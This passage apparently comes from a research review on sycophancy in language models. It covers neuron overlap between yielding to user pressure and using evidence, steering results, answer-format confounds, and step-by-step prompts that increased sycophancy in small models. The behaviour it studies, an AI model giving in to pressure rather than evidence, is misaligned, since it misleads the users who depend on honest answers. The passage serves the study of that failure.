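Ma and colleagues also looked for a mechanism shared by giving in to pressure and using evidence. They identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behavior. On one set of questions, 32 to 45 neurons were in both groups, depending on the model. The average changes in activations for the two behaviors also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

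This agrees with the pruning experiment but may overstate the overlap. The researchers compared each kind of message with a conversation that had no second message, so some of the similarity could come from the model receiving any second message at all, whatever it contained. Comparing both kinds with a neutral second message would show how much of the similarity this explains.

The two directions were at least partly separable. When Ma and colleagues removed the overlap from each direction, the number of steering settings that improved the use of evidence without increasing deference rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

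The answer format may also make the trade-off look more rigid than it is. Shapira and colleagues told models to answer with only an option's letter. *Room to Reconsider* found that when a model can't finish its reasoning, sycophancy and self-correction behave like two results of a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model has room to reason, the two separate, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

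Giving a model room to reason isn't enough by itself. In the study by Beigi and colleagues, step-by-step prompts made two of the small models more sycophantic. Reasoning probably helps only when a model does it well enough to test the claim instead of justifying it. Repeating the comparison of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but letting them write full answers, would show how much of their trade-off remains.
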